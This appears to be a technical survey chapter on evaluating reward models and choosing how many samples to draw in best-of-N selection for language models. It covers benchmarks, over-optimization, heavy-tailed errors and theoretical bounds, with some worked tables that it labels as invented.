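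Low pairwise accuracy can also mislead. Suppose a reward model reverses the order of the worst 90% of responses but ranks all other pairs correctly. It gets only 19% of pairs right. When choosing among 4 samples, it does worse than a random choice, but with 50 it returns a response at the 97.6th percentile on average, compared with 98.0 for a perfect model.

Real errors are less regular, but the spread of the scores can have a similar effect. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) models the scores of correct and wrong answers as two normal distributions. If correct answers score 1 point higher on average and both distributions have a standard deviation of 1, a correct answer outscores a wrong one 76% of the time. The figure is also 76% if the standard deviation is instead 0.75 for correct answers and 1.2 for wrong ones. But as N grows, the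 success rate of best-of-N approaches 100% in the first case and eventually falls toward zero in the second, where wrong answers get nearly all the highest scores.

Accuracy also depends on where the pairs come from. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) warns that benchmark accuracy can mislead when the benchmark's prompts and responses differ from those the reward model will score in use. Some benchmark pairs contain deliberately added errors, which can make the two responses easier to tell apart than two samples from one base model. The theoretical analysis in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) also measures a reward model's error by the pairs it orders wrongly.

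### Picking one response from several

Many newer benchmarks use one good response and several bad ones, and the reward model succeeds only if it scores the good one highest. Papers often call the result "best-of-N accuracy", although the responses are a prepared set, not N samples from one base model. *RMGAP* (2026) notes that this measure is stricter than pairwise accuracy because a single ranking error means failure.

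*PRMB* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 reward models and AI judges both on pairs of responses and on sets of one good response and four bad ones, using counseling sessions based on cognitive behavioral therapy. The good response was the original counselor's, and language models wrote the bad ones with subtle faults, such as judging the client. The model with the highest pairwise accuracy, 86.5%, picked the good response over four bad ones 67.0% of the time. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, used as a judge, was 78.0% accurate on pairs but picked the good response over four bad ones 73.4% of the time.

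Much of the drop is arithmetic, since a model that wins 86.5% of independent comparisons wins four in a row only 56% of the time. The change in ranking matters more to someone choosing between the two models, though the judge may have gained from seeing all the candidates together. *You Only Judge Once* (2026) lists two reward models for video tasks with pairwise accuracies of 68.4% and 67.0%, which picked the best response 44.8% and 36.6% of the time, respectively.

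### RewardBench 2

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a widely used test of this kind, built from 1,865 prompts. About 70% are previously unreleased questions that people typed into a chatbot, so a reward model is less likely to have been trained on them. Twenty language models wrote most of the responses.

| Domain | Prompts | How the good response differs from the bad ones |
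|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Two AI judges agree that it is accurate |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | It obeys a checkable rule, such as avoiding the letter "u" |
| Math | 183 | It reaches the right answer |
| Safety | 450 | It refuses or complies as the rubric for that kind of request requires |
| Focus | 495 | It answers the question asked, not a slightly altered one |
| Ties | 102 | It is one of several equally correct answers |

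In the first five domains, the reward model chooses among four responses, so random guessing would succeed 25% of the time. In Ties, it should score every correct answer above every wrong one, without scoring one correct answer much higher than another. For example, "red" and "green" are equally good answers to a request for a color of the rainbow. The overall score is the average of the six domain scores, each weighted equally regardless of size, so one Ties prompt counts almost five times as much as one Focus prompt.

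To test whether the benchmark predicts how well a reward model selects responses, Malik and colleagues had an 8-billion-parameter language model write 16 responses to each prompt from seven standard tests. Each of 113 reward models then selected the responses it scored highest. The Pearson correlation between a reward model's benchmark score and the average test result of the responses it selected was 0.87, where 1 would be a perfect positive linear relationship.

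Factuality scores correlated most strongly with results on the seven tests, and Math scores predicted math and coding results well. The correlation was weaker for Focus and Ties, which involve skills that the tests don't directly measure. IFEval (following precise instructions) and PopQA (short factual questions) were harder to predict than the other tests. Results on these two also correlated less with results on the other tests, so the difficulty isn't specific to RewardBench 2.

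A correlation of 0.87 is strong evidence that the benchmark can distinguish poor reward models from good ones. It is weaker evidence that the benchmark can distinguish among the best, because the 113 models had a wide range of scores. If both sets of results followed normal distributions, the correlation among the top tenth of reward models would be only about 0.59. The result is also stronger evidence about picking correct responses than about picking ones that people prefer, because six of the seven tests check responses against answers, rules or test cases.

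The benchmark predicted the results of training much less well. In an experiment with 17 reward models, those with scores from 49.8% to 68.5% produced similarly good language models. Some reward models with high scores did badly because they were built on a different language model from the one being trained. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) had earlier also found only a weak positive correlation between accuracy and training results. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) proves that some errors are harmless in training and others help, which may partly explain these findings.

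### Benchmarks for particular uses

A general benchmark may not cover what a developer's users care about, and three newer ones test narrower kinds of preference.

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether reward models can tell which answer suits a particular person. Gemini 3 Flash wrote two answers to each of 2,830 questions, one that met the user's own criteria and one that deliberately avoided them. The reward models normally received neither the criteria nor the user's history, and the best was 72–76% accurate in the three subject areas. Ma and colleagues attribute this accuracy to the overlap between personal criteria and general good sense. The answers that avoided the criteria were also somewhat worse in general. For questions about society and culture, human reviewers rated their helpfulness 4.30 out of 5, compared with 4.97 for the answers that met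 the criteria.

Giving Gemini 3 Flash the user's criteria raised its accuracy in judging the answers to 98–99%. Most of the errors therefore came from missing information about the user, which a better reward model could not have inferred from the prompt and response alone.

*Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tests whether reward models recognize responses that fit a culture. The benchmark has 8,576 sets of four responses covering ten cultures, each with its own language. Language models wrote the good responses using reference material about the right culture, and the bad ones using material that didn't match. The best judge, a large Qwen3 model, picked the good response 76.5% of the time.

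The researchers also edited responses to see what changed the scores. They changed the cultural facts in one version, and in others they removed the culture's name, switched the language or reworded the sentences. The strongest models' scores changed most when the facts did, but the weaker models' scores responded more to the surface changes. Any developer can run a test like this, and it can reveal a weakness that an accuracy figure doesn't show.

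*StoryAlign* (Xia, Peng and colleagues, 2026) introduces a story-writing benchmark with 1,133 sets of four stories. Four AI judges ranked the stories, and people checked the rankings or made their own when the judges disagreed strongly. The best existing model, GPT-4o used as a judge, picked the preferred story 66.3% of the time. Four existing scalar reward models did worse than the 25% expected from guessing, and the lowest scored 14.9%. Existing models tended to favor AI-written stories over human-written ones, which is probably part of the reason. The paper's own reward model, trained on about 100,000 pairs of stories, reached 75.0%.

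The scalar model Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 appears in three of these papers, scoring 75.3% on RewardBench 2, 72.3% on the cultural benchmark and 32.7% on stories. A developer who had seen only the first two scores would have had no reason to expect the third to be so low.

### Whether a single-score model encodes several properties

A scalar reward model might have learned about several properties even though it returns one number. *Probing Preference Representations* (Huo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training a small classifier to predict a label, such as "harmful" or "harmless", from the features the reward model uses to compute its score, without changing the reward model itself. If the classifier succeeds, the features contain information about that property. The paper tested harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, using labels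 from existing datasets, mainly HelpSteer.

In the easier version, with two labels per property, the best average among the 8-billion-parameter models was 79.6%, compared with 75.2% for a baseline built on a similar language model. No reward model ranked high on all six properties. Accuracy on harmlessness ranged from 54.5% to 90.9% across models.

The other results are harder to interpret. Five of the models scored exactly 90.9% on complexity, which suggests that their probes predicted the most common label every time. Even a successful probe shows only that the model encodes the information. The final layer may give that information little weight, so a model can encode correctness well and still give a wrong answer the top score.

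### How many reward models each correlation rests on

A study of whether a benchmark predicts results has only one data point per reward model, however many prompts the benchmark contains. The table includes the Spearman correlation for studies that used it. This correlation compares two rankings of the models and ignores the size of the gaps between models.

| Benchmark | Reward models | Use of the reward model | Correlation |
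|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 113 | Best-of-16 | 0.87 (Pearson) |
| Cultural awareness | 20 | Best-of-16 | strongly positive (Spearman) |
| Counseling | 9 | Best-of-16 | 0.70 (Spearman) |
| Personalized RewardBench | 6 | Best-of-16 | 0.26 (Spearman) |
| Cultural awareness | 17 | Training | above 0.77 (Pearson) |
| Probing | 10 | Training | above 0.8 for each property (Pearson) |
| Stories | none | none | not reported |

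Ma and colleagues emphasize that the correlation of 0.26 is higher than the 0.09 they found for each of two older personalized benchmarks. But with six reward models, swapping two adjacent models in one ranking could account for the whole difference. Random rankings of six models would typically give a correlation about 0.45 from zero in either direction.

Most of the disagreement comes from one small model, InternLM2-1.8B, which had the lowest accuracy of the six but came second at best-of-16. Without it, the correlation rises from 0.26 to 0.70. Ma and colleagues defend the rankings with narrow confidence intervals, based on roughly a thousand pairs per subject area. Those intervals show that they measured each model's accuracy precisely, but not that accuracy would predict how a seventh model does at best-of-16. The base model may also have lowered the correlation, because it had only half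 a billion parameters and its answers were probably very unlike the ones Gemini wrote for the benchmark.

The other small samples also have problems. The figure of nine for the counseling benchmark is inferred from the paper's p-values, and RewardBench 2 did almost as well there, with a correlation of 0.63. Zhou and colleagues also measured the quality of the selected responses by their similarity to a counselor's wording, which is a poor guide to whether they would help a client. For the probing benchmark, Huo and colleagues trained their ten reward models from two language models and five amounts of data, so almost any measure that improves with more data would correlate with the results.

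### A test on the base model's own responses

Benchmarks can help a developer narrow the choice to a few reward models. To find out how well one of them selects among responses, the developer has to test it on the responses it will score. The following procedure assumes batches of 16.

1. Collect a few hundred prompts that represent real use, leaving out any that went into training the reward model. Draw 16 responses to each from the base model, with the settings that users will get.
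2. Score all the responses and rank them within each prompt.
3. From each prompt, take the responses ranked first and second, then one at random from ranks 3–4, one from ranks 5–8 and one from ranks 9–16. For 400 prompts, this means labeling 2,000 responses and not all 6,400.
4. Have people who can recognize a good response label them, in random order and without seeing the scores. The warfarin question needs a pharmacist. Where an answer key exists, use that.
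5. Plot the average quality against the score rank.

A useful reward model produces a line that rises all the way to the first rank. The invented results below, for 400 medical questions, show a different pattern.

| Score rank | Acceptable answers |
|---|---|
| 1 | 58% |
| 2 | 66% |
| 3–4 | 68% |
| 5–8 | 60% |
| 9–16 | 41% |

The reward model is good at finding bad answers, since the responses it ranks in the bottom half are clearly the worst. But its first choice is acceptable less often than its second. Weighting each row by the number of ranks it covers gives an average of 52% for the whole batch, so best-of-16 gains only 6 points over a random pick. The 8-point gap between the first two ranks is a little more than twice its standard error. If the test had used only 100 prompts, a gap of that size could easily have been chance.

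Pairwise accuracy would barely reflect this problem. If answers within a batch are otherwise independent, the model correctly orders about 62% of the pairs with one acceptable and one unacceptable answer. Raising the share of top-ranked answers that are acceptable from 58% to 75% would help users a lot, but it would raise pairwise accuracy only to 64%.

The developer also needs to know how much a better reward model could raise the success rate. Labeling all 16 responses for some of the prompts gives the coverage, which is the success rate of a perfect selector. If coverage is 90%, the reward model in the example has captured 6 of a possible 38 points. Mistaken labels inflate the coverage, because a single wrong "acceptable" label makes a batch of 16 bad answers count as a success. A second person should therefore check the answers labeled acceptable in batches that have only one or two of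 them.

Labeling every response also makes the data reusable. Xia and colleagues had two annotators independently rank 16 stories from one base model for each of about 100 premises, and a senior annotator settled disagreements. They could then compare any two reward models by checking which model's choice was higher in the human ranking. With the smaller sample of five per prompt, the developer has to collect new labels for each new reward model, because its top choices may be responses that nobody has judged.

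The test should use the largest batch the developer might later draw, since the top score in a batch of 100 is usually higher than any in a batch of 16. The same labels can help the developer choose the batch size, N. It also helps to read the unacceptable answers that ranked first, because if many share a feature, such as a confident tone or a long list, the reward model probably overrates that feature.

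## Choosing how many samples to draw

Every extra sample takes computation, and it improves the chosen response little if the reward model is inaccurate. Suppose that the scores and true quality of a base model's responses to one prompt are jointly normal, with a correlation of 0.5. Among 100 responses, the highest score is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean. The quality of that response is on average 0.5 × 2.51, or 1.25, standard deviations above the mean. A perfect selector would do about as well with 6 samples. With 1,000 samples, the quality of the response chosen by the reward model is on average 1.62 standard deviations above the mean, which a perfect selector would match with about 12.

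The table extends this to other correlations. It also gives the pairwise accuracy, which for normal distributions is 1/2 + arcsin(correlation)/π.

| Correlation of score and quality | Pairwise accuracy | 100 samples are worth | 1,000 samples are worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 60% | 2–3 perfectly chosen | 3–4 perfectly chosen |
| 0.5 | 67% | 6 | 12 |
| 0.7 | 75% | 16 | 53 |
| 0.9 | 86% | 51 | 340 |

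Raising the correlation from 0.5 to 0.7 helps more than drawing ten times as many samples. The accuracy figures are for agreement with true quality and would be lower if measured against the noisy labels of individual raters.

For very large N, the equivalent number of perfectly chosen samples grows roughly as N raised to the square of the correlation. At a correlation of 0.5, this is the fourth root of N, so doubling the equivalent number eventually takes 16 times as many samples. Drawing more samples never lowers expected quality in this model, because a higher score always implies higher expected quality.

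### A checker that only accepts or rejects

Some selectors accept or reject each response instead of scoring it. Suppose 10% of the responses to a prompt are correct, and a checker accepts 90% of the correct ones and 5% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 responses, it accepts 90 correct ones and 45 wrong ones, so an accepted response is correct two-thirds of the time. The checker can't distinguish between the responses it accepts, so this rate is the same whether the developer draws 10 samples or 10,000. If only 2% of responses are correct, the checker accepts 18 correct ones and 49 wrong ones per 1,000, and an accepted response is correct about 27% of the time.

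The table shows how often the user gets a correct answer if the system returns an accepted response, or any response when the checker rejects them all.

| Samples | Coverage (10% correct) | Success (10% correct) | Coverage (2% correct) | Success (2% correct) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 2% | 2% |
| 4 | 34% | 30% | 8% | 7% |
| 16 | 81% | 60% | 28% | 18% |
| 100 | nearly 100% | 67% | 87% | 27% |

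With 4 samples, the success rate is close to coverage, so a better checker would improve it little. With 100 samples, the checker causes nearly all the failures on the easier prompt.

Acceptance multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by 90/5, or 18. On the easier prompt, it turns odds of 1 to 9 into 2 to 1, which is the 67% limit. Wrong acceptances matter much more than wrong rejections. A checker that accepted every correct answer would raise the limit only to 69%, while one that accepted half as many wrong answers would raise it to 80%.

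These rates have to hold for the prompt in question, since an average over many prompts can be misleading. If half of the wrong responses to a prompt contain the same mistake and the checker always misses it, an accepted answer is correct at most 17% of the time.

Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues (2025), in *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport*, derive a general formula for a system that draws responses until the checker accepts one. If p is the share of correct responses, a is the share the checker accepts, and J is the acceptance rate for correct responses minus the rate for wrong ones, the system falls short of perfect accuracy by:

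(1 − p) × (1 − (p / a) × J)

For the easier prompt, this is 0.9 × (1 − (0.1 / 0.135) × 0.85), or one third. The system needs 1/a draws on average, which is 1/0.135, or about 7.4, for this prompt. Mukherjee and colleagues use the term "saturation regime" for the range where the shortfall stops changing.

In *The Coverage Principle*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) prove that good coverage is necessary and sufficient for best-of-N to succeed. They measure gaps in coverage as the share of responses from a target model, one that does the task well, that the base model is at least N times less likely to write. Such a response will probably be missing from a batch of N, and best-of-N with about N samples falls short of the target by roughly that share. But their proof assumes that best-of-N selects responses using the true reward. With an imperfect reward model, good coverage is still necessary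 but no longer sufficient.

### How far selection moves from the base model

If a reward model gives its highest scores to a few bad responses, drawing more samples can lower quality, even when those responses are so rare that a test would probably miss them. Suppose one response in 10,000 is worthless but gets the highest possible score. A developer who labels 2,000 randomly chosen responses has an 82% chance of seeing none of these. Best-of-16 returns one only 0.16% of the time, but best-of-1,000 returns one 9.5% of the time, and best-of-10,000 63% of the time.

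In general, best-of-N returns any particular response at most N times as often as the base model writes it. It finds rare good responses by returning them more often than the base model writes them, and it does the same with rare bad responses that the reward model overrates.

Researchers usually measure the overall change by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the responses that best-of-N returns and those the base model writes. For best-of-N, this distance is at most:

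log N − (N − 1)/N

The formula follows from the ranking of responses alone. Let u be the share of the base model's responses that score below a given response. If there are no ties, best-of-N returns that response N × u^(N−1) times as often as the base model generates it. The divergence is the average logarithm of this ratio over the responses that best-of-N returns. The average of log u over those responses is −1/N, so the divergence is log N − (N − 1)/N. With natural logarithms, the divergence is at most 0.64 for 4 samples, 1.84 for 16, 3.62 for 100 and 5.91 for 1,000.

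Many papers treated the formula as exact until Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that it is only an upper bound. In their simplest counterexample, a model gives one of two answers with equal probability, and the reward model prefers one of them. At most, best-of-N can return the preferred answer every time, so the distance never exceeds log 2, or 0.69, while the formula grows without limit as N increases. The formula is nearly exact when a batch is unlikely to contain the same response twice, which is typical of long answers but not of one-word ones.

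A small distance often means that the selected responses still resemble the base model's, but it gives little protection against rare, overrated responses. As the number of samples increases from 16 to 10,000, the bound on this distance rises from 1.84 to 8.21, while the worthless response becomes almost 400 times as common.

Beirami and colleagues also show that best-of-N's win rate against a single response from the base model is at most N/(N + 1), even with a perfect selector. This limit is 94% for 16 samples and 99% for 100, so drawing more than 100 can raise the limit by at most one point. In the example with a correlation of 0.5, best-of-100 would win only about 83% of the time, 16 points below the limit. Closing most of that gap would require a better reward model.

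### The gold-model experiments of 2022

The best-known measurements of over-optimization come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), which used models from the GPT-3 series. Human labels would have cost too much, so the researchers used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. The gold model labeled 100,000 pairs of responses. The researchers trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of those labels and kept the rest for testing. They then selected responses with each proxy and scored the selected responses with the gold model.

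As N grew, the gold score of the selected responses first rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the distance log N − (N − 1)/N, the gain in gold score closely followed:

gain = d × (α − βd)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy, and the gain is largest at d = α/(2β). Gao and colleagues chose the formula for the gain using results for up to 1,000 samples, then tested its predictions on up to 60,000.

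The fall is slow when measured in samples. The table uses invented constants that put the peak at d = 2, or about 148 samples.

| Samples | Share of the largest possible gain |
|---|---|
| 4 | 64% |
| 16 | 90% |
| 148 | 100% |
| 1,000 | 95% |
| 60,000 | 66% |

With these constants, 60,000 samples do about as well as 4. A developer who stopped at 16 would get nine-tenths of the maximum gain with a ninth of the samples needed to reach it.

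Larger proxies, and proxies trained on more data, led to higher gold scores and less over-optimization. Proxies of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. A larger base model started from a higher gold score and gained less from selection, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance as a smaller model's.

To explain the fall, Gao and colleagues first consider a proxy that equals the gold score plus independent normal noise. The expected gold score then rises with the proxy score, at a rate of:

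variance of gold score / (variance of gold score + variance of noise)

At a correlation of 0.5, the noise has three times the variance of the gold score, so a quarter of the winner's lead is real. This share is always positive, so noise of this kind can reduce the gain but can't make the gold score fall. The fall has been attributed mostly to responses unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after extra length stops being useful.

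The experiment probably understates the problem in some respects. The gold model's labels were perfectly consistent, and the proxies had the same kind of architecture as the gold model, so they may have shared some of its errors. Replacing people with a gold model also leaves out the difference between what raters choose and what they want. However, reward models have improved, and in the joint-training experiments with up to 405 samples, a conventional reward model built on a 7-billion-parameter language model showed no clear over-optimization.

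### When a large error is the likeliest explanation

Independent errors can also remove the benefit of selection if very large errors are common enough. An error is heavy-tailed if the chance that it exceeds a given size falls more slowly than any exponential curve as that size grows. Normally distributed errors are light-tailed, because very large ones are extremely rare.

Suppose a response's score is its quality plus an error, and quality follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the error follows the same distribution, a score of 10 most likely comes from a quality of 5 and an error of 5, because two values of 5 are far more probable than a 0 and a 10. If errors are instead always positive and exceed z with probability 1/(1 + z)³, an average response with an error of 10 is more than 20,000 times as likely as a response with a quality of 5 and an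 error of 5. A very high score is then evidence of a large error but gives little evidence of high quality, so as more samples are drawn, the expected quality of the highest-scoring response eventually returns to the base model's average.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a similar result for training with a penalty on distance from the base model. If the proxy's error is light-tailed, weakening the penalty allows the true reward to rise without limit. If the error is heavy-tailed, some trained models can reach any proxy score while doing no better than the base model on the true reward, even if they stay close to the base model.

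Kwa and colleagues also searched for responses with extreme scores to estimate the tails of actual reward models. The results were consistent with light-tailed error, which is reassuring about those models. But they warn that heavy-tailed distributions are common in other applications, so future sources of reward may have them.

The worst outcome in the example is a response no better than average, because the errors are independent of quality. *When is Goodhart catastrophic* justifies this assumption by noting that earlier work had already shown how pursuing one goal can damage another, while it was less obvious that independent errors alone could cancel the benefit. Systematic errors, such as overrating confident text, can make best-of-N do worse than a single random sample.

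### Correct and wrong answers competing for the top score

For questions with right answers, best-of-N succeeds only if the highest-scoring correct response outscores the highest-scoring wrong one. In *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026), Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada work out how the result changes with N. If the scores of correct and wrong responses follow normal distributions with different means and spreads, the result follows one of four patterns, which they call phases.

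| Group with the higher average score | Group with the wider spread | Accuracy as N grows |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | Rises toward 100% |
| Wrong | Correct | Falls, then rises toward 100% |
| Correct | Wrong | Rises, then falls toward zero |
| Wrong | Wrong | Falls toward zero |

The averages determine what the second sample does. With two samples, selection matters only when one is correct and the other wrong. If p is the share of correct responses and A is the chance that a correct response outscores a wrong one, accuracy changes from p to:

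p + p(1 − p)(2A − 1)

This improves accuracy whenever A is above 50%. If 20% of responses are correct and A is 76%, accuracy rises to 28%.

With many samples, the spreads matter more. The highest of n scores from a normal distribution is roughly the mean plus √(2 log n) standard deviations. A group with a wider spread therefore eventually has the highest score, even if its average is lower. Setting the two maxima equal gives the approximate number of samples at which wrong answers catch up:

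n* = exp( (difference in means)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²) )

The table shows how sensitive this number is. In each row, correct answers score 1 point higher on average and have a standard deviation of 0.75.

| Standard deviation for wrong answers | Chance that a correct answer outscores a wrong one | n* |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 79% | about 3,000 |
| 1.1 | 77% | 59 |
| 1.2 | 76% | 12 |

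A reward model that can handle thousands of samples is three percentage points more accurate on pairs than one that can handle a dozen. The formula gives a rough estimate of the best number of samples. For example, it ignores how many responses are correct, although a rare correct answer has fewer chances to get a high score. In simulations with normally distributed scores, all four patterns appeared as predicted, and n* was close to the best number of samples.

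The theory also implies that a heavy tail in the overall distribution of scores does no harm if the correct answers are the ones in the tail. A developer therefore has to know which responses get the extreme scores, which the shape of the distribution alone doesn't show.

Even when best-of-N keeps improving, it improves much more slowly with an imperfect reward model than with a perfect one. If a fifth of responses are correct, about three more samples halve the failure rate of a perfect selector, whatever N already is. With an imperfect selector, the failure rate typically falls as a power of N. If it fell as 1/√N, for example, halving it would take four times as many samples.

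### How far real selection falls below coverage

Yano and colleagues tested the theory on an existing collection of 10,000 responses for each of 2,878 pairs of a problem and a language model. The problems came from three mathematics benchmarks and one programming-contest benchmark. The researchers scored the responses with six reward models ranked near the top of RewardBench 2, then simulated best-of-N 1,000 times for each N.

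As N grew, coverage rose quickly, but best-of-N accuracy often rose more slowly, leveled off or fell. Correct responses had higher average scores, but wrong ones often had a wider spread. If the scores are normally distributed, that combination eventually makes accuracy fall, though not necessarily at a practical N. When the difference in spread is small, the fall may not begin until N is in the thousands or far higher.

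*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) shows how much the choice of reward model matters when many samples are drawn. It reports best-of-8,192 results for four reward models, using responses from a small language model, Phi-3-Mini. The table gives the percentage change in accuracy relative to a single response.

| Reward model | GSM8K (school math) | MMLU (math and chemistry) | MATH (harder math) |
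|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | −5.6 | −5.6 | +3.3 |
| Gemma-RM | +4.1 | +7.6 | +15.4 |
| Llama-RM | +12.1 | +25.4 | +41.7 |
| ArmoRM | +13.1 | +16.2 | +21.7 |

The base model was the same in every row, so the differences come from selection. With OASST, the smallest of the four reward models, accuracy on the school math problems in GSM8K first rose with N, then fell, and was lower with 8,192 samples than with one. The apparent loss with OASST on MMLU may not be real, because the result has a margin of ±5.5. ArmoRM, which has 19 property heads, did slightly better than Llama-RM on GSM8K but gained only about half as much on MATH. With the same reward model, drawing many samples may therefore improve results substantially on one task but only a little on another.

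### Two theories of how well best-of-N can do

Huang and colleagues prove that best-of-N is suboptimal in general, even with the best possible N. Sriraman and Block prove in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) that best-of-N is optimal up to a logarithmic factor when N is well chosen. The results are compatible because they use different measures of both the reward model's error and the quality of the outcome.

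Huang and colleagues use squared error:

ε² = average of (score − true reward)² over the base model's responses

They judge the outcome by its average true reward, compared with a target that produces better responses than the base model. Let C be the average, over the target's responses, of how many times as often the target produces each one as the base model does. If the target returns only correct answers and a tenth of the base model's responses are correct, for instance, C is 10. With rewards between 0 and 1, and leaving out constants and logarithms, best-of-N falls short of the target by at most:

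C/N + √N × ε

The first term shrinks as N grows, because a larger batch is more likely to contain a response as good as the target's. The second term grows, because best-of-N can return overrated responses up to N times as often as the base model writes them. A small ε offers only limited protection. For example, if the worthless response that appears in one draw in 10,000 gets a score of 1 and every other score is right, ε is only 0.01.

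The two terms balance when N is (C/ε)^(2/3). For C = 10 and ε = 0.01, N is 100 and each term is 0.1. Huang and colleagues show that, in some cases, no choice of N makes the shortfall shrink faster than ε^(2/3) as the reward model improves. A more elaborate selection rule reduces the shortfall to √C × ε, about 0.03 in this example, and no method can guarantee an improvement on this by more than a constant factor.

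Sriraman and Block instead measure pairwise error, the average error over random pairs of responses from the base model. The error for a pair is 1 if the reward model and the true reward put the responses in opposite orders, one half if only one of them has a tie, and 0 otherwise. Without ties, pairwise error equals 1 minus pairwise accuracy. They judge the outcome by its win rate against the base model.

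Again leaving out constants and logarithms, their bound on the shortfall in win rate is:

N × pairwise error + the share of the target that N samples can't reach

The second part is the total amount by which the target's probabilities for responses exceed N times the base model's. Sriraman and Block prove that every method that samples from the base model and scores the results has a shortfall of at least about this size in some cases, even with the best choice of N. Best-of-N with a well-chosen N therefore has the best guarantee available.

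They argue that their measures are closer to practice, because developers train reward models on comparisons and often evaluate language models by win rate. Multiplying every score by 10 changes the squared error but not which response best-of-N returns.

A reward model can have a small error on one measure and a large error on the other. Multiplying all its scores by a positive constant can make the squared error large while the pairwise error stays at zero. Conversely, suppose half of the responses have true rewards between 0.500 and 0.501, and the reward model makes random errors of about 0.01 among them but gets everything else right. Its squared error is tiny, but it misorders half of the pairs within that group, which is about 12% of all pairs. These mistakes hardly matter to a user because the responses are almost equally good.

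The difference between average reward and win rate matters more. Suppose one method always returns a response at the 99th percentile of the base model's responses, with a true reward of 0.5, and another always returns one at the 99.9th percentile, with a true reward of 1. The second method doubles the average reward but raises the win rate by less than one percentage point. Huang and colleagues prove best-of-N suboptimal using cases that depend on rare responses with unusual rewards, which barely affect a win rate. Conversely, Sriraman and Block show that a small pairwise error doesn't guarantee a high average reward.

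When every response is either right or wrong, the two theories agree. The win rate against the base model is then one half plus half the gain in accuracy, so improving one improves the other, and in both papers best-of-N is close to optimal with a well-chosen N. Huang and colleagues used right-or-wrong tasks in all of their main experiments, and they suggest this is why their method often had no significant advantage.

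Which theory applies depends on what the developer cares about. For a poem, the win rate is a sensible measure, since most users want something better than ordinary. For the warfarin question, average reward is the better measure if it gives enough weight to serious harm, because one answer in a thousand that causes a serious bleed matters a great deal but barely changes the win rate.

Neither bound is much use for predicting how an actual reward model will perform. A reward model with a pairwise accuracy of 70% has a pairwise error of 0.3, so the Sriraman and Block bound exceeds 1 at about 4 samples. A shortfall in win rate can't exceed 1, so the bound then rules nothing out. Both bounds describe the worst case, in which the errors are concentrated among the responses most likely to be selected. If score and quality are jointly normal, a reward model of similar accuracy selects better responses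 on average as the developer draws more samples.

### Finding the best N from labeled batches

The results in both papers assume that N, the number of samples, is well chosen, but the formulas for choosing it depend on quantities a developer can't observe, such as the reward model's squared error against the true reward. A developer can choose N more directly by using the labels from the test on the base model's own responses.

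Take a batch of 16 responses, ranked by score, and imagine drawing only n of them at random. Best-of-n returns the response ranked k if the draw includes it and every other response in the draw ranks lower. The chance of this is:

C(16 − k, n − 1) / C(16, n)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The success rate of best-of-n is the sum, over all ranks, of this chance times the share of acceptable answers at that rank. Gao and colleagues used an estimator of this kind to get results for every smaller N from one large batch.

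In the invented test on 400 medical questions, 58% of the top-ranked answers were acceptable, compared with 66% at the second rank and 68% at ranks 3–4. Those figures give the following success rates.

| Samples drawn | Acceptable answers returned |
|---|---|
| 1 | 52% |
| 2 | 58% |
| 4 | 62% |
| 6 | 63% |
| 8 | 62% |
| 16 | 58% |

Without changing the reward model, the developer could gain 5 points by drawing 6 samples instead of 16. That gain is more than twice its standard error, but the differences between 4, 6 and 8 samples could easily be due to chance. Drawing 4 would be sensible, since it gives nearly the best result with a quarter as many samples as before. Coverage in this example is 90% with 16 samples, so even with the best N, most of the possible improvement would have to come from a better reward model or a more careful selection rule.

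## Guarding the selection against reward model errors

A developer who has to keep a flawed reward model can limit the harm from its errors by drawing fewer samples, lowering the scores of unusual responses, or combining several reward models. Each remedy needs something the score alone doesn't provide. Choosing how many samples to draw needs labels of true quality, identifying unusual responses needs a record of the base model's typical responses, and combining reward models needs other models that make different mistakes.

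### How quality can change as N grows

Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, study the average true reward of the response that best-of-N returns. They replace each score with its percentile among the base model's responses, which leaves the selection unchanged. Their main theorem is that, under conditions that best-of-N meets, the average true reward can follow only four patterns as N grows. It can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise.

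The theorem is titled "Inevitability of Reward Hacking", but it allows for over-optimization without guaranteeing it. A perfect reward model also satisfies the theorem's conditions, and quality rises throughout when one is used. The title misled Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), who cite the theorem in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* as proof that true reward inevitably declines.

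Khalaf and colleagues also state the theorem too broadly, for any bounded true reward. Suppose a response is good only if its score is in the bottom 20% or between the 90th and 99th percentiles. Best-of-N then returns a good response 29% of the time with 1 sample, 21% with 2, 70% with 20 and 37% with 100, so the trend changes direction twice. The conclusion does hold for best-of-N if average quality changes direction at most once as the score percentile rises. The invented test on medical questions fits this pattern, since the share of acceptable answers rises with the score and then drops near the top.

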